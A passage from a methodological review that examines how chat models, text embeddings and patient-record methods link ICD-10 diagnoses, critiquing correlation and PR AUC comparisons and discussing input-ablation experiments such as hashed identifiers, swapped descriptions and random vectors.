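| Fisher matrix | patient counts | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.079 |
| Jaccard co-occurrence | patient counts | −0.008 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| small code-only model | MIMIC-IV code sequences | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
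| Med-BERT | code sequences from other records | 0.060 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| BioClinicalBERT | descriptions | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| BERT | descriptions | −0.034 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Yandex Doc Search | descriptions | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

These results don't support one explanation over the other. DeepSeek's answers agree most with a model trained on patient records (0.115) and almost as much with a text measure (0.107). They agree least with a different text measure and a count of patients. For YandexGPT, agreement with the best text measure and with the best patient measure differs by only 0.001. Agreement depends more on which text or patient measure is used than on whether the measure comes from text or from patients.

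The confidence intervals are narrow (for example, 0.076 to 0.081 for DeepSeek and the Fisher matrix), and all exclude zero. With over a million pairs, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the pairs are not independent. Each category appears in more than 1,600 pairs, so one odd answer about diabetes affects many pairs.

### Why a good list can have a low correlation

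Weak correlations with existing measures can't show that chat models have little use for discovering new disease links, because a model that found many new links would also disagree with those measures. Ermilova and colleagues nevertheless took the correlations as a sign of this. The correlations may also understate how well the chat models agree with the other methods, because the chat models gave lists and the other methods gave a score for every pair.

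Suppose a model names 16 codes for each category, about 1% of the possible answers. If a named pair scores 1 and any other pair scores 0, then 99% of the pairs are tied at zero. Spearman correlation gives all the tied pairs the same rank, although the other measure puts them in order from fairly likely to absurd. If p is the share of pairs that the model names, and the other measure has no ties, the highest possible correlation is

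ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p))

For p = 0.01 this maximum is about 0.17, which a model would score if it named exactly the top 1% of pairs. A correlation of 0.1 could therefore mean quite good agreement. If the model named 5% of all pairs, the maximum would be 0.38, and the same 0.1 would mean weaker agreement. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the lists or explain how it turned them into scores. It describes some chat models' scores as averaging about 0.8 and others as clustering near zero, so the conversion may not have been the simple one assumed here.

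List length also affects the paper's other argument against chat models, that they produced a narrow range of links per code. To count links, the team treated a pair as linked if its score was in the top 5% of its matrix. For a method that scores every pair differently, this gives each category about 82 links on average, with many more for some categories than for others. A chat model that names 16 codes when asked about a disease can't produce 82, regardless of its medical knowledge. YandexGPT and Qwen had counts close to zero with little variation. DeepSeek had one of the wider ranges overall, and close to 100 links for most cancer codes. For the chat models as a group, the team kept only the links that all of them shared, which reduced the counts further. A fairer test would take the same number of codes per category from every method.

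### Precision, recall and the score that guessing would get

The paper also compares the methods using the area under the precision–recall curve (PR AUC). Precision is the share of a method's claimed links that are on the standard's list of links, and recall is the share of that list that the method finds. As the cut-off for calling a pair linked becomes less strict, recall rises and precision usually falls. The PR AUC is the average precision as recall rises. For example, if a method ranks ten pairs and the only two true links come first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first link and 2/4 at the second, so the PR AUC is the average of the two, 0.75.

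Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, but its PR AUC is roughly the share of pairs that are true links. If 5% of pairs are links, about 5% of any random selection will be links, whatever the cut-off. A PR AUC of 0.05 is then no better than chance, but it would be far better than chance if only one pair in ten thousand were a link.

Measured against the Fisher matrix, the six methods scored between 0.050 (DeepSeek) and 0.055 (Qwen). The two Yandex models both scored 0.051, and BERT and Med-BERT both scored 0.053. Ermilova and colleagues defined links as the top 5% of pairs when they counted links per code. If they did the same here, random guessing would score 0.05, and all six methods scored close to that. If they instead used only the 138 links they found to be statistically significant, random guessing would score about 0.00005. All six methods would then be about a thousand times better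 than guessing and nearly equal to one another, which is hard to believe.

The 138 significant links are also far too few to make up 5% of the pairs, so the standard must include pairs that were not significant in Fisher's test. A figure caption in the paper suggests that the matrix contains plain counts, from 0 to 91,108, of how often one diagnosis came before another. Pairs of diagnoses that are common in hospital have the highest counts, whether or not the two are related. Med-BERT was trained on patient records and still scored 0.053, so a low score against this standard is poor evidence that a model lacks medical knowledge. Jaccard co-occurrence scored highest, which is expected because it was calculated from the same patients.

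The PR AUC also hides how good a short list is. Imagine that a model names 1% of all pairs and that 20% of these are in the standard's top 5%. Its precision is four times what guessing would achieve, but it has found only 4% of the links. It gives no order to the remaining 96%, so they count at the chance level:

0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.056

Qwen's 0.055 could therefore come from a list four times better than chance, or from a much longer list barely better than chance. DeepSeek's 0.050 is not evidence that its list is better than chance. Reporting the precision of each list would have shown how it compares with chance.

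Agreement among the other methods was higher. The two description-based methods, BERT and Yandex Doc Search, scored 0.124 and 0.131 against each other, depending on which was the standard. Yandex Doc Search agreed better with Med-BERT, at 0.174 or 0.182, although Med-BERT doesn't use descriptions. The team suggests that Yandex's model had learned from medical text. It's also possible that both models reflect the ICD chapters, which were clearly visible in Med-BERT's embeddings. Under either explanation, the chat models' agreement with Yandex Doc Search doesn't show that they link diagnoses by similar wording.

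### What the methods linked to lung cancer

Lung cancer (C34) illustrates how much the methods' results differ. In the patient records, the ten diagnoses that most often occurred with it included type 2 diabetes, disorders of blood fats, high blood pressure, chronic heart disease and a personal history of other diseases. The same five were in the top ten for prostate cancer. Ermilova and colleagues call these genuine clinical patterns, and they may well be, but they are patterns of older hospital patients in general, so we can learn little from them about lung cancer in particular.

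The paper lists 14 categories that Med-BERT, Yandex Doc Search or YandexGPT linked to lung cancer (C34) but the patient records did not. Thirteen are tumours and the other is type 1 diabetes. Nine of the tumours have descriptions that begin "Malignant neoplasm of", as the description of C34 does.

The team found medical explanations for nine of the 14, but some of these conflict with how ICD-10 works. For instance, the team explains the link with adrenal cancer (C74) by saying that lung cancer often spreads to the adrenal gland. It does, but ICD-10 uses C74 for cancers that start in the adrenal gland and C77 to C79 for tumours that have spread. A patient whose lung cancer has spread there should have the codes C34 and C79. A model that answers C74 may have learned how lung cancer spreads but chosen the wrong code, or it may have matched the first three words of the code descriptions.

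The paper says that the other five lack clear mechanistic explanations and may be new discoveries, but at least two have well-known explanations. Smoking causes both laryngeal and lung cancer, and asbestos causes both lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. Shared causes like these are part of mechanistic knowledge, and textbooks described them long before these models existed.

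The team combined the ten matrices into a single catalogue of disease links, with more confidence in links that more methods had found. However, six of the ten methods (the three text embedding models and the three chat models) used the descriptions, so their results weren't independent. All six could link two diseases with similar names even if no patient had both. At least five methods linked lung cancer to each of eight categories, seven of which begin with "Malignant neoplasm of". Counting methods can't show whether that agreement came from the wording or from the diseases themselves.

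### The test of BERT against Med-BERT

The paper's most direct test of the wording explanation compares BERT, which saw only descriptions, with Med-BERT, which saw only codes, and leaves out the chat models. BERT linked 118,492 pairs that Med-BERT did not, and Med-BERT linked 116,482 that BERT did not. Each count is more than 5% of the distinct pairs, so the paper probably counts each pair in both directions. If so, the two models shared only about one in eight of their links, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance.

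The team then measured the cosine similarity between the descriptions in these pairs. It was above 0.9 for the pairs that only BERT linked. For the pairs that only Med-BERT linked, it was mostly below the average for descriptions from the same chapter, and sometimes close to 0.5. Ermilova and colleagues conclude that BERT relies mostly on textual similarity and that Med-BERT does not rely on it alone.

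The second half of the test measured similarity with BERT's own embeddings, which makes the result nearly inevitable. The pairs that only Med-BERT linked are by definition outside BERT's top 5%, so BERT's embeddings must give them lower scores than the pairs BERT linked. The paper doesn't name the model that scored the pairs only BERT linked. If that was also BERT, their high similarity is equally inevitable, because the team had selected them for it. A repeat of the measurement suggests that it was BERT. When the team added the code in front of each description, which they hadn't done when selecting the pairs, the similarities went as low as 0.75.

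The conclusion about Med-BERT is true but didn't need a test, since that model had no descriptions to rely on. The conclusion about BERT depends on what "textual similarity" means. BERT received only text, so its scores are textual by definition, but two embeddings can be close because of medical content as well as shared words. The team could have measured textual similarity with a simple count of shared words instead of BERT's embeddings, then checked whether, among pairs of diseases with no words in common, BERT gives related pairs higher scores than unrelated ones.

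Whatever the answer, it would not apply to DeepSeek, YandexGPT or Qwen. These models are thousands of times larger than BERT, learned from far more text, and were answering a question about patients. To test them for the effect of wording, a researcher would need to see how their answers change when the wording does, but Ermilova and colleagues always gave them the code and the description together.

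### Sorting pairs by real links and shared words

Even without changing the prompt, a better choice of pairs would reveal more. A researcher can sort pairs into four groups, according to whether the diseases are really linked and whether their descriptions share words, and then measure how often the model names the second diagnosis when given the first. The following rates are invented, for two imaginary models:

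| Group | Example with type 2 diabetes (E11) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| real link and shared words | O24, diabetes mellitus in pregnancy | 90% | 80% |
| real link only | N18, chronic kidney disease | 70% | 15% |
| shared words only | E23.2, diabetes insipidus | 30% | 70% |
| neither | K35, acute appendicitis | 5% | 5% |

For model A, a real link raises the rate by 60 points when the descriptions share words (from 30% to 90%) and by 65 points when they don't (from 5% to 70%), an average of 62.5. Shared words raise the rate by 20 points for linked diseases and 25 for unlinked ones, an average of 22.5. So model A relies mainly on real links but makes some mistakes because of wording. For model B, the averages are 10 points for a real link and 65 for shared words.

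If a researcher chooses pairs carelessly, nearly all of them can fall into the first and last groups. This can happen, for example, when the linked pairs come from within ICD blocks, where names tend to be similar, and the unlinked pairs are picked at random. On those two groups, model A scores 90% and 5%, and model B scores 80% and 5%. Model B would seem only slightly worse, although it is mostly matching words.

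The averages can mislead if the two effects depend on each other. Suppose a model names the diagnosis in 90% of pairs with both a real link and shared words, 10% of pairs with only one of these, and 5% of pairs with neither. Its average effect would be 42.5 points for both real links and shared words, yet it would miss most complications whose names share no words with the original diagnosis. Reporting all four rates would show this. With 200 pairs in each group, the margin of error for model A's averages would be about 5 points, or more if the same diagnoses appear in many pairs.

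The groups also need to be similar in other respects. Diabetes insipidus is in the same ICD chapter as type 2 diabetes, while chronic kidney disease is in a different one. A model that simply named diseases from the same chapter would therefore seem to be matching words. To rule this out, each pair needs a counterpart from the same chapter. For type 2 diabetes and diabetes insipidus, a suitable counterpart is type 2 diabetes and E70, a category of rare inherited disorders that includes phenylketonuria. E70 is in the same chapter, and its description shares no words with "Type 2 diabetes mellitus". If a model names diabetes insipidus much more often than E70, the chapter can't explain the difference.

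How common a diagnosis is matters too. High blood pressure is in so many adult records that a model could name it every time and often be right. If the real links in the test mostly involve common diseases and the unlinked pairs mostly involve rare ones, that habit will look like medical knowledge. The researcher can match the pairs by how often each diagnosis occurs, as with diabetes insipidus and E70, which are both rare. When there aren't enough good matches, a statistical model can adjust for the differences:

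log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b·R + c·W + d·R·W + e·S + f·F

Here q is the probability that the chat model names the second diagnosis. R is 1 if the two diagnoses have a real link, W is 1 if their descriptions share words, and S is 1 if they share a chapter; each is 0 otherwise. F is the logarithm of the number of patients with the second diagnosis. The estimate of b shows the effect of a real link when the descriptions share no words, c shows the effect of shared words when there is no real link, and d shows whether each effect depends on the other.

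The design depends on an accurate list of real links. A list of only the statistically significant or most frequent pairs would leave out too many real links. A sensible approach is to use pairs on which patient records and doctors agree, and to leave out the doubtful ones. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose patients with several conditions at once, instead asked a language model which diseases occur together, because each of its source records contained only one condition. That may be good enough for inventing realistic patients, but using the model's answers as the standard here would only show whether one language model agrees with another.

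### How often text mentions two diseases together

A model could also do well on all four groups by learning how often disease names appear together in its training text. Medical writing often mentions type 2 diabetes and kidney disease together, for example. This would count as associational knowledge, because the association is real and doesn't depend on shared words. But writers don't mention diseases in proportion to how many patients have them. Textbooks regularly list phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour, as a cause of high blood pressure, yet fewer than one in a hundred people with high blood pressure have it, so a model that relied on these pairings would name it too often.

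Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, directly compared training text, models and patients, but they paired diseases with groups of people, not with other diseases. They searched the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text, and counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for ethnic groups and genders. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. They used ten sentence patterns, such as one stating that patients with a disease are usually from a certain group, and recorded the group to which each model gave the highest probability. Official American health statistics supplied the real rates for only 15 of the diseases.

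To compare the rankings, the team used Kendall's τ. It takes every two groups and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is A, C, B, then two of the three pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 1/3. The average τ between the models' rankings and the real rates was close to zero for ethnicity and gender. The real rates covered only men and women, so τ for gender can only be 1 or −1 for each disease, and an average near zero means the models ranked the two correctly about half the time.

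The models' rankings usually matched the Pile somewhat better than real rates, especially for gender, but word counts explained only part of their answers. The top-ranked ethnic group often differed between the models and the text. Indigenous people ranked second from last in the text for 86 of the 89 diseases, but the models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all of them. For gender, the larger models matched the text less closely than the smaller ones, and agreement was no better for diseases that appeared more often in the text. The counts were rough because the search could not distinguish "white" as an ethnic group from "white" in "white blood cells". Other models of the time, including Llama 3, matched real rates no better, with no τ above 0.35. All of these models are now old, and how a model links diseases to groups of people may differ from how it links diseases that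 occur together.

More recent evidence comes from drugs. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared the diseases a drug treats, its indications, with the conditions that make it dangerous, its contraindications. They took three of each for 574 drugs from the PrimeKG knowledge graph and searched for them in Wikipedia and in research abstracts. Famous drugs have longer articles, so the team compared each drug only with itself and combined the results into one odds ratio:

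odds ratio = Σ (I⁺C⁻ / N) / Σ (I⁻C⁺ / N)

For each drug, I⁺ and I⁻ are the numbers of indications that the text names and omits, C⁺ and C⁻ are the same counts for contraindications, and N is the total number of facts. The result was 2.19, so the odds that the text named an indication were about twice the odds that it named a contraindication for the same drug. Official American drug labels mentioned both about equally often, so the contraindications weren't simply too obscure to write about.

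The models' accuracy followed the same pattern. Rayeed and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to choose the right disease from five options, where guessing gives 20%. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 32% to 50% on indications but only from 22% to 27% on contraindications. Accuracy on uses without official approval was in between, and Wikipedia's coverage of the three kinds of fact ranked in the same order. The gap remained when the wrong options were close relatives of the right disease, a control similar to matching pairs by ICD chapter. Other models might do better, since the largest one tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the Qwen model that answered the disease questions.

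This pattern makes the frequency explanation plausible, but it is a correlation, as Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge. They searched Wikipedia and research abstracts, not the text the models had learned from. Even among the facts that Wikipedia states, the largest model got 84% of the indications right but only 40% of the contraindications. The team suggests that articles describe a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists. The way a text presents a fact may therefore matter as well as how often the fact appears.

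The words for a single disease can be rare too. *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found that models perform better on clinical jargon that is more frequent in major training datasets, and that much of the jargon in doctors' notes rarely appears there. ICD descriptions can be just as rare in training data, so a model may miss a link between diseases described in official wording even if it would recognise them under their everyday names.

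A researcher could separate these effects by counting the training passages that mention both diseases in each pair and comparing pairs with similar counts. This requires a model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo-2, and a search that includes synonyms, so that "renal failure" counts as well as "kidney disease". If the model still names pairs with a real link more often than pairs without one, frequency of mention can't be the whole explanation. If the difference disappears, the model may be reflecting how often people write about the two diseases together, even if it never matches words in their descriptions.

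## Removing the words from the input

A more direct way to find out whether a model relies on wording is to take the words away. In an input ablation, a researcher removes or replaces part of the input, repeats the prediction and measures how much it changes. Diagnoses allow several replacements, and each removes something besides the words. The table shows what they would do to a record that normally contains "E11, Type 2 diabetes mellitus":

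| Replacement | What the model receives | What it can still use | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| code alone | E11 | the code's place in the ICD, and anything the model remembers about the code | the wording, unless the model can recall it |
| meaningless identifier | the same invented label, such as X7Q2, at every mention | which visits and patients share the diagnosis | the wording, the code and all prior knowledge of either |
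| another event's description | "Acute appendicitis" | realistic medical language | the match between the name and the disease |
| new code token | one new symbol, with an embedding that starts out random | which visits and patients share the diagnosis | everything the model learned about the diagnosis from text |
| random vector | a fixed list of random numbers in place of an embedding | which visits and patients share the diagnosis | any likeness between one description and another |

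Meaningless identifiers, new tokens and random vectors are mainly useful for models that then train on patient records, where they can learn what tends to occur with each symbol. A chat model that has not seen the identifier X7Q2 can only guess, but its guesses help interpret its answers for real codes. If it names high blood pressure as often for X7Q2 as for E11, a diabetes code, its answer for E11 probably reflects how common high blood pressure is rather than a link with diabetes.

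### Checking whether the model knows the codes

Suppose a model names kidney disease when given "Type 2 diabetes mellitus" but not when given only "E11". It may have relied on the wording, or it may not have learned what E11 means. A test that uses only codes therefore needs a control in which the researcher asks the model what each code stands for.

Early models did badly on this control. In Lee and Lindsey's January 2024 tests, some models made most of their errors on rare codes, while others also did badly on common ones. A wrong answer could still be partly right. For example, GPT-4 described T58.93XA as the toxic effect of chlorine gas in an assault, at the first visit. The gas should have been carbon monoxide, but the rest was correct. Lee and Lindsey also cite *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., *NEJM AI*, 2024) as evidence that GPT-4 led in the reverse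 task too, producing codes from descriptions.

*Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications* (Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) tested eight open models on 12,542 ICD-10 codes, both from description to code and from code to description. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the right code for 31.9% of the descriptions. Given the code, it reproduced the official description exactly for 2,131 codes, or 17%. It was right in both directions for only 942 codes, about 7.5%. This matters for predicting one diagnosis from another, because a model that receives E11 and should answer N18 has to read one code and write another.

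The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Qwen2.5-72B found 3.1% of the codes when asked directly and 17.6% when told to reason step by step, so testing with a single prompt can seriously underestimate how many codes a model can find. For ICD-11, the newer revision, even Llama-3.1-70B found only 0.3% of the codes. The best model in the study dates from 2024, and the study left out commercial models, which may do considerably better.

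Requiring an exact match can fail a model that has identified the right disease, such as one that answers "chronic renal failure" for N18, "Chronic kidney disease". The study's less strict measure, ROUGE-L, can score a wrong disease above a correct synonym. It finds the longest series of words that two descriptions share in the same order, then combines the fractions of each description that the series covers. "Chronic renal failure" shares one word in three with the description of N18 and scores 0.33. "Type 1 diabetes mellitus" is the wrong disease for E11, but it shares three words in four with that code's description and scores 0.75. Scoring answers by shared words brings lexical overlap back into a test meant to remove it. It would be better to have a doctor score the answers or to check them against a list of accepted synonyms.

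A model that misreads a code, and so fails the control, can still get enough information from it to predict related diagnoses. For example, a model that mistakes E11 for E10, type 1 diabetes, can still use the code to predict kidney disease. Lunardi and colleagues measured how far the models' wrong answers were from the right ones in the ICD hierarchy. The average distance was between 2.9 and 4.8, depending on the model, out of a maximum of 14.

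GPT-4 did better than the open models in a test of codes from the older ICD-9, reported in *Memorize and Rank* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It gave the exact definition for 48% of codes and the right code for 45% of definitions, compared with 0.6% and 4.7% for LLaMA2, an open model from 2023. The team also trained several models to memorise the classification, and these sometimes learned to match codes and definitions in only one direction, so researchers have to test both. GPT-2 medium, for example, learned to give the definition for 98% of the codes but could not produce a single code from its definition.

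The control makes a large difference to the interpretation. Imagine a chat model that names a known companion for 60% of diagnoses when it has the descriptions. With codes alone, it succeeds for 55% of the codes whose meaning it knows and 10% of the others. If it knows 40% of the codes, its overall rate is

0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 10% = 28%

If the model did equally well on both groups of codes when it had the descriptions, its score fell only 5 points on the codes it can interpret. Most of the overall drop from 60% to 28% would then come from codes it can't interpret, rather than from heavy reliance on wording.

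### Codes without descriptions

*Large Language Models for Drug Overdose Prediction from Longitudinal Medical Records* (Al Nahian, Delcher and colleagues, 2025) compared codes with descriptions as input to GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. The team gave the model up to 30 of each patient's earlier visits, taken from American insurance claims, and asked whether the patient would have a drug overdose within the next 7 or 30 days. Each test set had 900 patients, 300 of whom had an overdose. The team tested the model before and after fine-tuning it (training it further) on 900 other patients.

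The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| | Window | F1 with descriptions | F1 with codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| without fine-tuning | 7 days | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| without fine-tuning | 30 days | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| after fine-tuning | 7 days | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| after fine-tuning | 30 days | 72.6 | 71.7 |

The differences are small. In the first row, descriptions led to 154 correctly predicted overdoses and 113 false alarms, and codes led to 152 and 125. The team repeated the comparison with summaries that counted each diagnosis, procedure and drug instead of listing visits. Across both formats, descriptions did better in seven of eight comparisons, so they may have a slight advantage.

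Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can use codes effectively, which seems right for this task. But GPT-4o may still rely on wording. The most common diagnoses in the data included high blood pressure and anxiety, whose codes appear in many documents. If the model has learned what these codes mean, it can supply the descriptions itself, and removing them from the prompt has little effect. The team didn't ask GPT-4o what the codes meant, so how often this happened is unknown.

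The prompts also kept many other words, and were on average only 25% shorter. The paper describes replacing the descriptions of diagnoses and procedures, so the names of prescribed drugs apparently stayed in. Those names were useful, since prescriptions alone gave an F1 of 36.7 in the 7-day test without fine-tuning, compared with 51.0 for diagnoses alone. Overdoses have their own diagnosis codes, so predicting one is fairly close to predicting a diagnosis, but the study covers only this outcome. A model might do well with codes for overdoses and badly with a rare complication whose code it has hardly ever seen.

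### Meaningless identifiers and swapped descriptions

A meaningless identifier prevents the model from recalling the description. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) tested this with tEHR, a system that turns hospital records into text for a language model. For each event, such as a diagnosis, drug or laboratory test, tEHR writes out the official description, any measured value and the time since the previous event.

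The main version uses Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trains it in two stages on MIMIC-IV. In the first stage, the model reads the records of about 290,000 patients and learns to predict each next word piece. In the second, it learns to estimate the probability of a particular outcome from everything in the record up to a certain time. Both stages leave the model's original weights W₀ unchanged and add a correction:

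W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

A and B are two narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀, r is their shared dimension, and α sets the size of the correction. Training changes only A and B, so it needs far fewer computing resources, and most of the network still works as it did for ordinary text.

The team then replaced the descriptions. In the "hashed" version, each kind of event got its own meaningless identifier, which stayed the same wherever the event appeared. In the "scrambled" version, events of the same type within a patient's record exchanged descriptions. The next table gives the AUROC for four outcomes, averaged over three training runs, together with a version that uses new code tokens and two models that never had descriptions:

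| Input and model | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original descriptions, Mistral-7B | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| meaningless identifiers, Mistral-7B | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 |
| swapped descriptions, Mistral-7B | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| new code tokens, Mistral-7B | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
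| codes, Transformer | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| counts of codes, XGBoost | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |

Replacing the descriptions with hashed identifiers lowered the AUROC for death in intensive care by 0.121. The chance that a patient who died was ranked at higher risk than one who survived fell from 89% to 77%. The AUROC for the other outcomes fell by 0.039 to 0.092. These drops are much larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which had standard deviations below 0.002. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Mistral's knowledge of medical language contributes to its predictions.

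That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the words contribute. XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, received only the number of times each code appeared, without descriptions, measured values or the order of events. It still predicted deaths in intensive care better than Mistral with identifiers (0.817 against 0.766). The identifiers carried the same information about which events had occurred, but Mistral did not make full use of it. Some of the drop therefore comes from the difficulty of teaching a language model thousands of unfamiliar labels. It is also unclear from the paper whether the team repeated both training stages with the altered text. A model trained on normal descriptions and given the identifiers only later would do badly just because they were new to it.

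Swapping the descriptions avoids strange labels, because every event still has a normal medical name. The AUROC fell by similar amounts, between 0.047 and 0.096, so familiar medical language isn't enough if the names belong to the wrong events. However, the paper describes the swap as taking place within each patient's own record. A patient with diabetes, kidney disease and a broken hip would still have all three names, but at the wrong times, so a model that only needed to know which diseases a patient had would lose little.

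Swapping descriptions did more damage to laboratory tests. If sodium and potassium exchange names, a normal sodium level of 140 becomes a potassium level that no living patient could have. Measured values matter for these outcomes, since removing them all lowered the AUROC for death in intensive care to 0.851. Attaching them to the wrong tests may do more harm than removing them. The drop from swapped descriptions therefore doesn't measure how much the diagnosis names contributed.

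For diagnosis-to-diagnosis prediction, a better design would swap descriptions across the whole classification, so that E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, carried the description "Acute appendicitis" in every prompt. A chat model given both would be using the code if it predicted kidney disease, a complication of diabetes, and the description if it predicted peritonitis, an infection that can follow a burst appendix. The test would show which part of the prompt determined the model's answer, but not whether the model had medical knowledge.

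tEHR provides limited evidence about similar wording because death and readmission are yes-or-no outcomes, with no second description for the words in the record to match. The benefit of descriptions must come from something else, such as knowledge that septic shock is dangerous, or words that let the model treat several kinds of heart failure alike. tEHR also predicts pancreatic cancer, a diagnosis, from British general-practice records, but the hashed and scrambled results cover only the hospital outcomes.

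### New code tokens

Gupta and colleagues also trained a version of Mistral that receives each code as a single new token. The embeddings of these tokens started out random, and training followed the same two stages. They intended this version as a control for model size. If tEHR did well only because Mistral has 7 billion parameters, the version with new tokens should do equally well.

For death in intensive care, the AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.772. It fell by similar amounts for two of the other outcomes, but for readmission it fell only from 0.775 to 0.766, although the paper describes all the reductions as similar. Descriptions seem to have helped much less in predicting readmission, perhaps because it depends on information that can be read just as well from codes, such as how often a patient has been in hospital before.

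The code-based Transformer, a much smaller network that learned the codes from scratch, without descriptions or a language model, reached 0.866 for death in intensive care. Mistral lost 0.115 when it received new tokens instead of descriptions, and the Transformer scored 0.094 higher than this version of Mistral. The remaining 0.021, the Transformer's gap to Mistral with descriptions, is a better estimate of what descriptions added, although it also reflects differences in network and training method.

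Mistral probably did badly with new tokens partly because it had little chance to learn them. The first training stage took 5.45 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) with new tokens, against 85.11 hours with descriptions and 96.11 for the Transformer. Descriptions explain part of the gap because they make the same records much longer, at about seven word pieces for a typical event. But the times differ by a factor of nearly 16, and training stopped when performance on separate validation data no longer improved, so the version with new tokens may also have stopped earlier. It had to learn thousands of embeddings from scratch, while most of the network remained set up for ordinary language.

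Another of the team's experiments tested the value of descriptions separately from these difficulties. It used the same Transformer, but each code's embedding started as a language model's representation of the description instead of random numbers. Training took almost the same time. The AUROC rose slightly for return to intensive care (from 0.773 to 0.778), was almost unchanged for return to hospital, and fell for the two death outcomes (from 0.866 to 0.843 and from 0.911 to 0.897). So the descriptions brought no consistent benefit when the network had enough records to learn from. Full tEHR still did better than either Transformer, which suggests that the benefit depends on how the model uses the text, or on the language model itself.

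MERA, the system in *Memorize and Rank*, is closer to the question because it predicts diagnoses. It too gives each code its own token, but the model learns the codes' definitions before it is trained on patient records. Ma and colleagues first trained it to give the definition of a code, the code for a definition, and the chapter or smaller group to which a code belongs. They then trained it on MIMIC-III, an older set of hospital records, to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit from those at earlier visits.

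The researchers measured recall@20, the share of the actual diagnoses that appear among the model's 20 highest-ranked guesses. The version based on LLaMA2 scored 47.5% with memorised definitions and 43.9% without any information about what the codes meant. It scored 45.0% when the definitions were in the prompt instead of memorised. The researchers attribute this smaller gain to the length of the definitions, which left less room for the patient's history.

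Most of MERA's performance therefore didn't depend on definitions. Even without them, it scored higher than the best earlier system in the comparison, which reached 41.3%. Removing the part of training that teaches the model to tell correct diagnoses from others in the same ICD group had a much larger effect, lowering recall@20 by 10.3 points.

The source of the 3.5-point gain is also unclear. The memorised material included each code's chapter and group, so some of the gain may come from the ICD hierarchy rather than the codes' meanings. The definitions could help through shared words or through medical knowledge. The input during prediction contained only codes, but the model had already learned the words that went with them, so lexical overlap could still have played a role. A model that can recite definitions also doesn't necessarily use them well. The smallest GPT-2 model gave 96% of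 the definitions correctly and had a recall@20 of 32%, while LLaMA2 gave 99% and reached 47.5%.

### Random vectors

Random vectors also remove all likeness between descriptions, and they avoid the need for a language model to process strange labels. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) used them in *PORTER* to test a model of records from a Toronto children's hospital. PORTER turns each event description into an embedding with BioLORD, a small medical text model. A second network takes the embeddings in order, along with any measured values, and learns to predict the next event. The team trained it on about 220 million events and used its internal states to predict 74 outcomes, including transfusions, abnormal laboratory results and long hospital stays.

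For the comparison, the team gave each description a fixed list of 4,096 random numbers, scaled to length 1, and trained the second network again. The cosine similarity between two such lists is nearly always close to 0, with a typical deviation of

1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016

Type 1 diabetes is then no closer to type 2 diabetes than to appendicitis. But each description gets the same numbers every time, so the network can still learn from the records which events occur together.

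| Test | Average AUROC with BioLORD | Average AUROC with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| same hospital, same descriptions | 0.884 | 0.879 |
| same hospital, different descriptions | 0.848 | 0.780 |
| MIMIC | 0.823 | 0.812 |

When the descriptions stayed the same, replacing their embeddings with random numbers lowered the score by only 0.005. A version of the model that used a standard fixed list of codes also scored 0.884, the same as PORTER. With this many records, a network can learn nearly everything it needs about an event from the events around it. A model that uses text embeddings can therefore predict well even if almost none of its accuracy comes from the text.

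Renaming the events changed the result. The patients and outcomes stayed the same, but the descriptions came from the hospital's own system instead of a standard vocabulary. Only two descriptions appeared in both sets. Practically every event was new to the network with random vectors, and its AUROC fell to 0.780. This was well above 0.5, probably because the network still had the measured values and the timing of events. With BioLORD the AUROC was 0.848, because a new name for a familiar event often had an embedding close to that of the old name.

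This shows that text embeddings can recognise the same event under another name, which is what BioLORD's developers trained it to do. With 0.1 billion parameters, BioLORD did better on the renamed events than Qwen3 (0.840), a general text model with 8 billion. But recognising synonyms is different from learning which diseases occur together. PORTER's second network learned those associations from patient records, and the text model only helped it apply them to new names.

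Random vectors did nearly as well as BioLORD on the adult patients in MIMIC, although only 1,153 descriptions exactly matched those from Toronto. But matching descriptions can be very common ones, such as routine blood tests, and Guo and colleagues trained the final step of each prediction on MIMIC patients. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that wording hardly matters when a model moves to another hospital. They also tested predictions of outcomes such as transfusions and readmission, not of a patient's next diagnoses.

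Unlike PORTER, a chat model can't use 220 million events to learn what a random vector or an invented label stands for before it answers. PORTER's small loss shows that records can replace text as a source of associations, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or GPT-4o could do without the descriptions in a prompt.

### Why a drop does not reveal its cause

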